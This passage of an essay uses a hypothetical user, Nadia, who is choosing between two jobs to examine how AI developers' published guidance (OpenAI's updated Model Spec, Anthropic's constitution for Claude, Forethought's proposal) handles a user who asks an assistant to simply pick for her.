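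They also say that people often need to keep revising their answers to personal questions as they learn more, so the assistant should not treat her decision as final. To find out whether she has a new reason to reconsider, it can ask what has changed. If her mother has a fall in October, Nadia has such a reason, and the assistant should help her think again. If she writes at two in the morning after a dull week, it might say, "You decided this on Friday, knowing there would be weeks like this one. Has anything happened since then? If not, we can talk about the week."

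This requires the assistant to remember her decision without holding her to it. On Chang's view, Nadia can withdraw a commitment whenever she likes, so "you said you were committed to the laboratory" is not an argument for staying there. A note of what she gave up, and why, would be more helpful, because it would let her see whether she is about to return to her old life on worse terms.

### What the developers' rules leave open

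OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents about how their models should treat people in Nadia's position. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included the aim to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as was safe and feasible. OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values behind the new version as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

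In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage most relevant to Nadia, where OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise consequences a user has overlooked and help her reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. OpenAI's examples are a user who might regret sending an angry email and one who might see that the harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments".

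Both examples assume that reflection would favour one option. Nadia has been reflecting all week, and further reflection could lead her to either option, depending partly on what the assistant brings up. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new version's added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when a case is difficult.

Nadia's "just tell me" is difficult because two of OpenAI's values conflict. Faithfulness to her intent favours giving her a pick, while supporting her agency favours helping her choose for herself. Newsroom America describes the new guidance on agency as a default, and Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override principles at the user's level of authority. If the guidance on agency is at that level, her request may be enough to override it. The assistant still could not honestly tell her that the laboratory was better.

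Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles of action. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wants. Anthropic also asks Claude to be frank, and considers it a failure of honesty to give a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy or placate someone. It wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because Claude talks to so many people that a small nudge could have a large effect on society.

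This gives fairly clear guidance on candour. If Claude could see that Nadia was about to lose custody, it would be evasive to say "Both paths have real value". It would be frank to say "I have found no ranking" if that were true. The worry about nudging many people counts against telling everyone in her position to stay. Wellbeing is harder to apply. Nadia might sleep on Thursday night if Claude picked for her, but a habit of asking it to pick might be bad for her over several years. Anthropic's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Nadia would surely endorse letting Claude draft her letters. She might not endorse letting it choose her job, or she might be grateful that its choice had ended a miserable week.

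Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes wording for such documents that would make the AI "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker" and have it ask clarifying questions. The wording fits what the assistant did from Monday to Thursday. It doesn't settle what the assistant should do on Thursday night, because human advisers often say which option they would take and still leave the decision to the person who asked. A developer who wanted to settle this could add an example with no obvious answer, in which a user choosing between two defensible jobs has no more facts to find and a deadline at noon, has heard that there is no ranking, and still asks for a pick.
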